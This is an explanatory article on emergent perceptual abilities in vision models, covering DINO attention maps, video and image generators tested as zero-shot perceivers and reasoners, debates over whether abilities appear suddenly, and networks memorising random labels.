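The attention keys of models trained to fill in patches depended heavily on position. In MAE, the bottom-left corner of every picture tended to fall into the same cluster regardless of what it showed. DINO's keys depended on position much less. In most models, the effect was also weaker in the patch vectors that a block passes on, which developers normally use. The large version of DINOv3 was an exception. Strips along the top and bottom of images fell into clusters matched to "ceiling" and "floor" even when the pictures contained neither. This surprised the researchers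 because DINOv3 encodes only the relative positions of patches.

Across models and layers, segmentation tended to be worse where the position effect was stronger (a correlation of −0.59). Part of this correlation follows by definition, because any dependence on position beyond that of the human labels is itself an error. Yu, Franzen and colleagues suspect that position effects explain why the large DINOv3 model segmented worse than the smaller base version in their test, but they acknowledge other possible causes.

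### DINOv2 and DINOv3

Developers now use DINO's successors mainly as general-purpose components. They freeze the network and train a small addition that converts its patch activations into categories, distances or outlines. Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million selected images and DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion images. The largest DINOv3 model has 7 billion parameters. Long training tends to make patch activations less consistent, so DINOv3 adds a training term, called Gram anchoring, that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

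This development has made the activations better for training something on top of them, but the raw attention maps less useful. In the experiments by Sunagad and colleagues, adding the patch loss raised the score of a simple trained segmentation layer from 16.4 to 28.7. Lin and colleagues, however, reported a drop in unaided object-finding. One known problem is that DINOv2 uses some background patches to store information about the whole image, so its attention maps light up where there is no object. A later version includes spare vectors, called registers, to hold this information. Yu, Franzen and colleagues found that registers also removed most of the position effect in the large DINOv2, but left its segmentations noisier.

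DINOv2 still contains information about objects, since a small classifier trained on its activations can tell whether two patches belong to the same object. To find out what such classifiers draw on, Fel, Wang and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute trained a second network to rewrite each of DINOv2's patch vectors as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 32,000, which they call concepts. In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), they report which concepts mattered for different tasks. Segmentation relied on concepts that are active along the boundaries of objects, while depth estimation relied on three groups of cues that people can also use with one eye closed.

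Classification relied partly on a stranger kind of concept, which the researchers named "Elsewhere" concepts. When a picture contains a certain object, these concepts are active across the picture except on the object itself. A heat map of such a concept would highlight the background, although the concept depends on the object being there. The dictionary comes from one training method, and another might divide the activations differently. But if such concepts are common, a heat map that fails to cover an object is poor evidence that the network has not detected it.

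## What can image and video generators do besides making pictures?

Researchers have to look inside the DINO network to find object outlines. Generators can be tested more directly because they output pictures. A user can supply a photograph and ask for the same scene with every object filled in with a flat colour. If the coloured shapes match outlines drawn by people, the generator can separate objects, even though learning to remove noise from images or clips doesn't require it to produce such a picture.

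### Prompting Veo 3

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tried this on a large scale with Veo 3, a video generator made by Google, their employer. They gave it an image as the first frame and a written instruction, and it returned an eight-second video. They did not change its weights. They analysed 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured.

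The researchers generated 12 videos for each of the 62 tasks, which included sharpening a blurred photograph, rolling a burrito and sorting numbers. They took even one success in 12 as a sign that the model has the ability, and a success rate close to 100% as a sign that it is reliable.

On 50 photographs with hand-marked edges, the video generator Veo 3 scored 0.77 for edge detection, compared with 0.90 for a specialist program. Veo 3 scored lower partly because it traced leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators had skipped. For segmentation, it reached a Jaccard score of 0.74 on 50 images that the researchers had chosen to be easy, with one to three large objects each. In mazes on a 5 by 5 grid, where a red circle had to reach a green one without crossing a wall, Veo 3 solved 78% and its predecessor Veo 2 solved 14%.

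All of these figures are the best of ten attempts. If a model solves a maze with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

With p = 0.14, this comes to 78%. Veo 3 may therefore have solved as few as one maze in seven on a single attempt, and Veo 2 as few as one in 65. The true single-attempt rates are higher if some mazes were much easier than others. This kind of scoring is practical for mazes because a simple program can check each route and discard the failures. Picking the best segmentation, however, requires already having the correct outlines. The segmentation score also uses the best frame of each video, and ten eight-second videos at 24 frames a second contain 1,920 frames. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the best-frame score is an upper limit on performance. They also report results for the last frame, which can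 be too low because Veo often continues to animate a scene after completing the task.

Another problem is that Google's service passes each instruction through a language model, which rewrites it before Veo 3 receives it. The researchers think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles and Veo 3 only drew the answers. They therefore gave images of the mazes, a symmetry task and a robot navigation task to a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not solve them reliably. This makes it less likely that the rewriter solved those tasks, but it doesn't cover the rest of the 62. Gemini did outperform Veo 3 on small mazes typed out as text, so part of its difficulty was reading the images.

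The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. In symmetrical pattern completion, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points on familiar shapes and 64 on random patterns. Segmentation scores rose from 0.66 to 0.74 when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one. The researchers suggest this is because green screens are common in video. If so, Veo 3 segments objects partly by reproducing a production technique that appears often in its training data.

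### Can a video model reason?

Wiedemer and colleagues compare the frames of a video to the steps a language model writes out on the way to an answer, and call the process "chain-of-frames". The comparison is loose, because diffusion models usually denoise all the frames of a clip together instead of finishing one before starting the next. But a video of a circle moving through a maze still shows a route, and viewers can see an error in it.

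In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 on harder problems. Five experts chose cases, mostly from existing benchmarks, in 12 categories, including 3D geometry, charts and medical images. The researchers generated six videos per case and rated the results good, moderate or bad. They assembled the cases into a benchmark, MME-CoF, and used it to compare Veo 3 with other generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2.

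Veo 3 could sometimes trace a short path with few branches, but it almost always failed on long paths with many branches, making wrong turns and sudden jumps. In another case, it had to follow an exact sequence of steps but repeatedly drifted to an eye-catching square in the middle. When it had to fold or assemble 3D shapes, parts often ended up misaligned or passed through each other. Guo and colleagues concluded that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, but may be useful alongside other systems.

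The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. One tests whether Veo 3 can ever complete a task and the other whether it does so reliably, so a model that solves one maze in seven could pass the first test and fail the second. Guo and colleagues also used only a handful of hand-picked cases per category, which can reveal a weakness but can't show how common it is.

A failed video doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong moves or drew the right ones badly. To separate these, *VGI-Bench* (2026) includes the full solution, such as an exact sequence of moves, in the prompt for seven tasks, so the model only has to carry it out. If the video is still wrong, planning cannot be the only problem.

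In *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026) show that tests may also underestimate video models by using simple drawings instead of realistic images. In their drawings, a ball, shown as a white circle, rolls down black lines into one of three buckets. An image editor turned each drawing into a photorealistic image of a billiard ball on wooden shelves, with everything in the same position. Veo 3.1's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 59.3%, where guessing would give 33%, and that of Omni Flash, a newer Google model, from 56.3% to 67.5%. Scenes that looked three-dimensional but had unnatural textures did not significantly help most models, so realism seems to matter more than depth.

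These are average results for single attempts, which makes them easier to interpret than best-of-ten scores. Repeated attempts can help without access to the answer if the most common bucket across the videos is used as the prediction. With 20 videos per drawing, this raised Veo 3.1's score from 41.3% to 50.0%. The researchers also automated the redesign of pictures for other tasks, which eliminated over three quarters of the errors on some of them. However, those gains are for the best of 20 redesigns, so selection inflates them too.

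Geirhos and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made of sketches can seriously underestimate what video models can do, and their results support this. But they also show that the ability depends on the scene looking like ordinary footage. The ball's route is the same in both versions, so a model that had learned a general rule for objects on slopes should rely less on details like the wood grain.

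### Turning a generator into a perception model

When prompted, a generator may recognise an object correctly but still return a picture that a program can't score. Developers can correct this with tuning, which means briefly continuing the training on examples of the desired output.

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) tuned Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, to create Vision Banana. They mixed a very small proportion of vision tasks into the generator's original training data and expressed every answer as a colour image. A prompt might ask for all skateboards to be coloured pure yellow, and a program then collects the pixels closest to that yellow. For depth, the colours follow a scale that a program can convert back into distances.

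| Task | Vision Banana | Best rival not trained on the benchmark's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining an object from a description (overlap, %) | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| The same, when the description requires inference (overlap, %) | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| Labelling every pixel of a street scene (overlap, %) | 69.9 | 65.2 |
| Finding every separate instance of a thing (combined score) | 47.5 | 24.6 |
| Depth (share of pixels close to the true distance) | 0.929 | 0.918 |
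| Surface direction (average error in degrees, lower is better) | 18.9 | 19.6 |

The rival in the first three rows is SAM 3, Meta's specialist segmentation model, which had help from a language model in the first two. Vision Banana had such help in the second and fourth rows. The table excludes rivals trained on a benchmark's own data, which affects the comparison. With such training, SAM 3 scores 54.1 on separate instances, ahead of Vision Banana's 47.5, and a specialist model for street scenes scores 84.2.

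Tuning did not noticeably damage the generator. People preferred Vision Banana's pictures to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time when the models generated images from text and 47.8% of the time when they edited images. Gabeur and colleagues take all this as strong evidence that the original generator already had the necessary representations and that tuning mainly taught it an output format.

A video generator can be converted in a similar way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, built GenCeption from Wan 2.1, an open video model from Alibaba. Wan normally produces a clip from noise in 50 steps, at each step estimating the difference ε − x₀ between the noise ε and the clean video x₀. GenCeption instead takes a real video with no added noise, processes it in a single pass and reverses the sign of the output, which makes the output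 more like an ordinary video. Further training turns that output into a depth map, a mask or whatever else the prompt specifies.

Most of the tuning data came from 7,500 computer-generated videos, made with 800 digital people and 200 recorded motions. Three more synthetic collections brought the total to 8,080 videos. Tuned on all of these, GenCeption produced depth estimates that were wrong by an average of 7.1% of the true distance across three benchmarks. VGGT-Ω, a specialist model tuned on about three million videos, had an error of 6.7%, and Depth Anything 3 had an error of 9.6%. These video counts exclude each model's earlier training. The version of GenCeption tuned only on videos of single people also produced plausible results for animals, robots and groups, although Wang and colleagues show this with examples, not measurements.

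GenCeption scored 69.0 on MeViS, a set of videos with descriptions of moving objects, compared with 57.5 for SAM 3 assisted by a language model. This score deserves less weight than GenCeption's other segmentation scores because Wang and colleagues list MeViS among their training sets, although they also state that they used no training data from their test benchmarks.

Newer work combines generation and perception in one model. *GenSight* (2026) describes a model with a second stream that produces depth and motion maps from partly denoised video. It can do this while generating a new clip, or in a single pass after adding noise to an existing one.

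### What tuning reveals and what it adds

A model's success after tuning does not by itself show that it had the ability beforehand, because tuning changes the weights and the tuning examples contain the answers. For instance, the masks used to tune Vision Banana came from other models at Google, so it could have learned part of its skill from them.

As a control, Wang and colleagues gave the same tuning to a network of the same design with random weights, and it barely learned. Performance improved when they kept more of the pretrained layers. The tuning data alone therefore could not have taught the task. This does not prove that Wan already estimated depth, since general-purpose features, such as edges and textures, would also help a network learn the task.

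They also tuned models with other kinds of pretraining on the same 7,500 videos. The smaller Wan model, with 1.3 billion parameters, had a depth error of 12.2%. A video masked autoencoder with a billion parameters had 15.4%, and V-JEPA, with 0.6 billion, had 28.1%. V-JEPA belongs to the same family as V-JEPA 2 and predicts activations instead of pixels. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind argues video generators already contain the world models computer vision*, Yann LeCun, who championed that approach at Meta, considers generative video models a dead end. The comparison is only weak evidence against his view on this task, because the models also differ in size, design and training data. GenCeption uses Wan only to analyse existing footage, so its scores are little evidence of whether video models correctly predict how objects will behave.

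Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash (2025) ran a more demanding test in *GEN2SEG*. They tuned two generators to give each object in an image its own colour: Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and MAE, a patch-filling network pretrained only on ImageNet photographs. They tuned both using only masks of indoor furnishings and cars, then tested them on people, animals, paintings and luggage X-rays.

Their training loss leaves the choice of colours to the network. Each pixel p inside object i incurs a penalty that grows with its distance from the object's average colour μᵢ. Each pixel outside the object incurs a penalty of

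1 / (1 + ‖p − μᵢ‖²)

which is largest when its colour is the same as the object's and shrinks as the colours move apart. A third term pushes the average colours of different objects apart. The loss thus rewards grouping pixels into objects without mentioning what any object is.

About a third of the masks in the tuning data had no category label and might have covered some of the test objects. The strictest version of the experiment therefore ignored the areas around these masks. In this version, the tuned model scored 53.7 on large everyday objects of types outside the tuning data, close to the 57.0 of the original Segment Anything model (SAM), which was trained on 1.1 billion masks of all kinds. On intricate structures such as wires, the tuned model scored 44.1 and SAM scored 16.8. On small objects, the tuned model scored 7.3 and SAM scored 56.9. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash blame the low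 score on low image resolution and pretraining that favours large, central subjects.

Since furniture masks cannot teach a network what a cat looks like, something learned in pretraining must carry over. The full MAE scored 44.6 on the large objects. A standard segmentation program given the same masks and the same MAE weights, but without MAE's picture-producing half, scored 1.4. DINO, with a borrowed component for producing pictures, scored 35.0. It found objects but often merged neighbouring ones. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash suggest that DINO merges them because its training rewards similar outputs for a picture of two cats and a crop that contains one. The borrowed component may also have put DINO at a disadvantage.

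### Perception without tuning

The most direct way to find out what tuning adds is to test models without it. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) compared 20 models on 500 images from each of 11 benchmarks. Their test, ProbeGen, gives image generators only a written instruction, allows one attempt per image, and applies the same fixed procedure to every answer. The generator has to paint the target white and the rest black for segmentation, produce a greyscale map for depth, and put a red dot on every item for counting.

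The table gives average overlap with the correct mask, out of 100.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Descriptions requiring inference | Paintings | Manga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Specialists* | | | | |
| SAM 3 with a smaller language model | 69.8 | 60.7 | 63.5 | 13.7 |
| SAM 3 with a larger language model | 72.3 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 18.0 |
| SAMTok | 77.6 | 34.3 | 75.5 | 14.5 |
| *Generators* | | | | |
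| Nano Banana Pro | 72.0 | 70.2 | 81.8 | 55.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 37.9 | 41.6 | 64.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-Edit | 32.0 | 25.2 | 49.4 | 13.0 |

SAMTok leads on the benchmark of ordinary photographs, which it had trained on. On manga, a style far from most specialists' training photographs, Nano Banana 2 scored 55.4, while the specialists scored between 13.7 and 18.0. But this advantage was mainly limited to two Google models. GPT-Image-2 beat all the specialists on manga but not on paintings, and the other generators did not beat them on either.

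Specialist models estimated depth much more accurately than the generators. On indoor scenes, Depth Anything V2 had an error of 4.5% and Nano Banana Pro 12.3%, even after Di and colleagues adjusted the scale of each map to fit the true distances. Specialists were also much faster. Depth Anything V2 processed 828 images a minute, while Qwen-Edit processed 1.5 on the same hardware.

Many failures had little to do with perception. Some models returned the photograph almost unchanged, and older versions of GPT-Image redrew the scene, so their masks did not line up with the original. On a smaller sample, GPT-Image-2's score rose from 24.6 to 52.5 when the prompt specified a white object on a black background. A generator may therefore score low only because it did not produce the required format, but it is hard to explain a high score without some ability to locate the object.

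The results also help to explain Vision Banana's success. Nano Banana Pro segments well before any tuning, so much of that ability was already present, as Gabeur and colleagues claimed. But without tuning, no generator could reliably map surface direction, and the Nano Banana models produced convincing pictures with the wrong values. Vision Banana slightly outperforms the best specialist on this task. Tuning may have taught it the colour code for directions, or some of the geometry itself. Di and colleagues regard both the format and a shortage of training examples as possible causes of the original failure.

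Even ProbeGen cannot establish that an ability is emergent. Di and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean only that they did no tuning of their own. Companies rarely disclose what their generators trained on, so outsiders can't verify that a task was new to the model. Qwen-Edit, for example, had a depth error of just 5.6% on indoor scenes, but its developers had reported that its training included depth estimation. The manga result is better evidence of emergence, because masks of manga characters are probably a tiny part of any generator's training data. But an image editor could still have learned something similar from ordinary requests, such as removing the background from a drawing.

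### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A video model can receive its examples as pictures. Wiedemer and colleagues showed Veo 3 grids of four squares. The top two squares demonstrate a change to an object, and the model has to apply the same change in the bottom row. They also report early signs that Veo 3 can extend a rule from visual examples.

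*Unifying Video Tasks via Spatiotemporal Analogy* (2026) applies the same layout to video. Its model, VIGEO, receives a grid with a demonstration and a new video, and generates the missing quarter. This allows one model to handle tasks as varied as camera control and video editing without written instructions. Its developers trained VIGEO on such grids, so its ability to learn from demonstrations is not emergent.

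They also found that a familiar type of query could override the demonstration, so that the model performed the task it associated with that type of query instead. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the demonstration. A better test would pair a familiar type of query with a demonstration of an unusual task, so that only a model that follows the demonstration can answer correctly.

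## Do these abilities appear suddenly?

Most claims that abilities appear suddenly come from tests in which a language model receives a few worked examples in its prompt. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues plotted scores on such tests, including one of three-digit addition, against the computation used in training. On a test of word meaning, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than guessing, but a Google model with 540 billion parameters did better. If abilities do appear suddenly, tests on small models give little warning of what larger ones will do.

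### Harsh metrics and smooth progress

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a task needs ten correct steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps correct | All ten correct |
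|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The model gains more correct steps between the first and second rows than between the second and third. But the all-or-nothing score rises by 11 points and then by 49, so the second gain looks like a breakthrough.

A small test makes an ability seem to appear more suddenly than it does. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of failing all 100 problems on a test, so it appears to lack the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of requiring a perfect one, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size.

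Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in another way. A model gets full marks if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so with two options, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes its mark from zero to one. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tests, appeared under either multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. For one family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities the models gave to the options instead.

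Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no abrupt transitions in vision models. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, attributes this to the more forgiving metrics that vision researchers use. To test whether the choice of metric could explain abrupt transitions, the team tried to produce them in small vision networks by changing only how the networks were scored.

Researchers trained networks to squeeze small photographs through a narrow layer and rebuild them. As they widened the layer, the average squared error fell smoothly. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error fell below a fixed cut-off, the larger networks suddenly seemed able to rebuild images, at least for some cut-offs. They got the same effect with transformers that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only when the transformer classified every character in a sequence correctly.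 Convolutional networks for handwritten digits behaved similarly, especially when the researchers tested only a few network sizes.

The mazes that Wiedemer and colleagues gave to Google's video generators are also all-or-nothing tests, because a route that crosses a single wall fails. The lowest likely success rates per attempt are one in seven for Veo 3 and one in 65 for Veo 2. If a route takes ten independent moves, those rates correspond to 82% and 66% of moves correct, a much smaller relative difference.

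### Jumps that remain under other metrics

These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created every published jump. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported cases are mirages.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six of their tasks, the loss improved among small models while the usual scores stayed flat. They still considered harsh scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", since jumps also occur in classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to produce a long answer without a mistake. The multiple-choice argument explains some of these jumps, but later studies found others that it doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores on two sets of exam questions against each model's training loss. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell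 below a certain value, and this threshold remained when the researchers scored probabilities instead of right and wrong answers.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, repeating the training with different random seeds, which set such things as the starting weights. The results fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure of error, so harsh scoring alone cannot explain the split.

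Researchers also disagree about how to measure a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* criticises a score that Schaeffer and colleagues used, which divides the total rise in results by the typical difference between models of neighbouring sizes. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a score of 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, even though the last model scored 70 points higher than the one before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

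Apart from the work on random seeds, the research so far concerns sudden changes between smaller and larger models. An ability might also appear suddenly while a single model trains. Small image generators are well suited to studying this because researchers can control exactly which pictures the models are trained on.

### Combining shape, colour and size

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on pictures of a single object. The object was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. Each picture came with three digits specifying these properties instead of a written caption. The training pictures covered only four combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. To draw any of the other four, the models had to combine changes they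 had seen only separately.

The researchers measured success with three small classifiers, one each for shape, colour and size. They multiplied the probabilities the classifiers gave to the requested properties, so a picture scored well only if all three were right.

By the fourth pass through the training data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes. It still made most objects red, the more common colour in training, until about the tenth pass. Around the twentieth, it began to use blue correctly for new combinations that differed from a training example in one property. The small blue triangle differs from every training example in at least two properties, and the model drew it in red until about the fortieth pass, when it switched to blue rather suddenly.

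A simple formula describes why combinations arrive late and quickly. If a model has probability p of learning each basic ability in one time step, and never forgets it, the chance that it has learned all n of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, the chance of having learned a given ability is 64% after 20 steps and 95% after 60. The chance of having learned all ten abilities is 1% after 20 steps and 62% after 60.

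This is almost the same arithmetic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain away jumps. When Okawa and colleagues averaged the three properties instead of multiplying them, progress on the small blue triangle looked smooth. They consider the smooth curve misleading, because a small red triangle does not match the prompt. The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the multiplication is part of the measurement or part of the task. It is part of the task for someone who needs an image with all three properties correct, but the separate properties are more informative for forecasting what a larger or longer-trained model will do.

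The order of learning does not depend on this choice. Colour, measured alone, held the model back until late in training. The order did depend on the data. The model learned to change colour from about ten pictures of large blue circles, but it learned to change shape only when the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. When the training data was arranged less helpfully, the model came to associate small size with triangles and drew small triangles when prompted for small circles. Further training on a missing combination did not correct this.

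The same order held only partly for photographs of celebrities, described by gender, hair colour and whether the person was smiling. One new combination improved before some of the combinations in the training data. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between men and women in the photographs.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model may also be able to draw a combination before it does so on request. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) simplified the task to circles that vary in colour and size. They trained a diffusion model on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested whether it could draw small blue ones.

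Early in training, the model drew something close to one of the training combinations in response to the new prompt. Which one depended on how strongly each property changed the pixels. If the two sizes differed a lot and the two colours only a little, the model learned size first and drew small red circles. Later, its output shifted quite abruptly towards small blue ones. The researchers suspected that at this point the model could already vary colour and size independently, but that the prompt did not yet activate this ability properly.

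They saved copies of the model throughout training and tried three ways of getting a small blue circle from each:

- They gave the ordinary prompt.
- They added or subtracted the components for particular properties, such as "blue", in the network's activations.
- They exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

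In five training runs, the ordinary prompt worked almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps in some and never worked in the others. Changing the activations and exaggerating the prompt each worked in all five from about 6,000 steps. Between those points, the model had what Park and colleagues call a hidden capability, meaning that a systematic intervention can make it produce the right output but ordinary prompting does not. They compare it to a bilingual person who usually speaks only one of their languages, so that a listener who never prompts the other will underestimate what the person knows.

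The interventions do not seem to supply the missing ability themselves, because the same interventions failed on earlier copies of the model, and two quite different ones began to work at about the same point in training. In another test, the researchers took the part of the finished model that processes the prompt and inserted it into earlier copies. This transplant also began to work at about the same time, in cases where the finished model responded to ordinary prompts. The later training therefore seems mainly to connect the prompt to an ability that is already there.

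Vague captions lengthen the delay. In a version with red and blue shapes, the researchers removed the word "red" from half the prompts for red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle. The model succeeded after about 1,000 steps when given an exaggerated prompt, but three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps when given an ordinary one.

In a test on celebrity photographs, the training data contained no women wearing hats. Ordinary prompts still failed to produce one after two million training steps, but changing the network's activations worked from about 500,000 steps. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simple artificial pictures. They distinguish their result from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later begins to succeed on new ones. One reason they give is that the training data never included the combination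 they tested.

The gap between the interventions and the prompt is firmer evidence than the steepness of either curve, because the steepness depends on how a classifier judges the pictures. The gap also implies that a commercial image generator may still have an ability when a prompt fails to produce it, so finding a new prompt that works doesn't show that the ability has only just appeared.

### The order in which one video model learned

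Researchers cannot control the properties of natural video so neatly, but they can still test a model repeatedly as it trains. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained BabyZWM on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The model receives one full frame and 10% of the patches of another, taken less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The loss is the squared pixel error.

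The researchers draw other abilities out of the trained model by making a small change to its input and comparing its predictions before and after. To outline an object, they shift one patch of it and see which other parts of the predicted frame move too. To estimate depth, they track how points shift between the views of two side-by-side cameras, since nearby things shift more.

They repeated these tests throughout training and recorded when each ability reached 80% of its total gain. The total gain was the best score at any stage minus a baseline, which was chance level for depth and physics and the untrained model's score for the other two.

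| Ability | What the test measures | Share of training needed for 80% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Which of two points is farther away | 4.6% |
| Intuitive physics | Whether the predicted frame is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame | 8.7% |
| Optical flow | Where points move between frames | 17.4% |
| Segmentation | Which pixels belong to one object | 69.8% |

Depth and physics rose steeply and levelled off early, while optical flow and segmentation improved throughout training. The depth measurement is calculated from optical flow, so the model must already have been estimating motion to some extent when its depth score rose. The early rise therefore doesn't show that the model learned depth before motion. Rough motion estimates are probably enough to decide which of two points is farther away, but not to follow a point precisely. Depth and physics were also the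 only tests with just two possible results.

Aw and colleagues warn that the order in which abilities appear is partly due to differences in the tests' difficulty, metrics and maximum scores. The results are good evidence that abilities outside the objective improve at very different rates within one training run. They do not establish a natural sequence, and comparing them with the ages at which children acquire the same skills would be a mistake unless children and models were given the same tests.

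### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues define emergence as requiring a small set of higher-level variables that predict what the system will do, so that the lower-level details no longer matter for the prediction. Their definition does not require abruptness, so under it none of these curves can show whether an ability is emergent. A program that works only once its last line is in place also improves in a jump, and nobody would call that emergence.

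Some researchers set a higher bar for claiming emergence in trained networks than in physical systems. When atoms form a crystal, simple parts following simple rules produce new properties that nobody designed. Training, by contrast, adjusts every weight individually to capture structure in complex data. They therefore expect anyone who claims emergence in a network to identify both the higher-level variables and the internal mechanism that produces them.

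Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the debate about metrics overlooks the main issue. A network's ability to recognise cats is spread across its weights rather than held in any single neuron or layer, and he considers this a reason to call it emergent. By that standard, almost everything a trained network does would qualify, including the task it was trained to do, so calling DINO's outlines emergent would no longer mark them as unusual.

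Few findings in vision clearly meet the stricter standard. Krakauer and colleagues accept one case in a convolutional network, from work by Guth and Ménard that was still in preparation. The statistical pattern of the network's weights changes from one mathematical form to another at the point where its error on new data peaks before falling again. Krakauer and colleagues also find it promising that some networks' visual features line up in regular patterns from layer to layer.

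DINO's attention maps and Veo 3's maze solutions do not qualify on their own, because neither identifies internal variables that explain the behaviour. The object units in the scene-trained network do not qualify either, because no single unit reliably indicates its object. The small diffusion models come closer, because two quantities, colour and size, predict what they will draw, and changing these inside the network changes the picture accordingly. But the researchers supplied both with every training picture, so the simple description did not come from the images alone.

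Nobody labelled the objects in the children's videos used to train BabyZWM, yet when researchers shift one patch of an object, the model often predicts that the rest will move with it. "Things move as wholes" is a much shorter description of that behaviour than a list of the model's weights, and it lets us predict the results of shifts nobody has tried. To satisfy Krakauer and colleagues, researchers would still need to find what represents an object inside the network and show that the predictions depend on it.

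## Has the network learned a rule or stored its examples?

"Things move as wholes" is a rule, so it covers cases that nobody has listed. But a network with millions of weights may not need rules, because it might have room to store its training examples with the right answers. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) measured how much room ordinary image classifiers have by giving them a task that no rule could solve.

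### Training on random labels

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one, so two similar pictures of frogs might be labelled "truck" and "bird". Nothing in a picture then helps predict its label, and a network can get the training labels right only by storing them. The researchers kept the same networks and training settings, and repeated the test on ImageNet.

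| Network and collection | Training labels | Training images correct (%) | New images correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | True | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | True | 99.5 | 59.8 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Random | 95.2 | 0.1 |

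These figures come from training without the usual measures against overfitting. On new images, the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. On the training images, they did almost as well as networks trained on true labels, and their training took longer by only a small factor. Networks also fitted the labels when random pixels replaced the photographs.

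Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 100,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.6 million in the small Inception network. A perfect score on training data is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a rule. The result also rules out the explanation that networks succeed on new images because they can only represent simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that these networks generalise well even though the set of functions they can learn is not simple.

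A network can memorise some examples and learn a rule from others. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. The networks had stored the wrong labels while learning the pattern in the correct ones. A network can learn something even from purely random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on different images. The earlier training sometimes helped, because the networks had picked up properties of the images themselves, but it sometimes did harm.

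### What new images add

Testing on new images exposes a network that has only stored pairs of images and labels. It does not expose a method that stores its examples and compares new images with them. Zhang and colleagues built such a method for CIFAR-10. It scores a category for a new image x by adding up a contribution from every training image xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

K measures how similar two images are, and the researchers solved for the numbers αᵢ that make the formula fit every training label exactly. The method works because similar images tend to have the same label. It classified 54% of new images correctly when it calculated similarity from the pixels, and 83% when it used the outputs of a convolutional network whose 32,000 filters were random. The second result is higher than AlexNet's in the table above.

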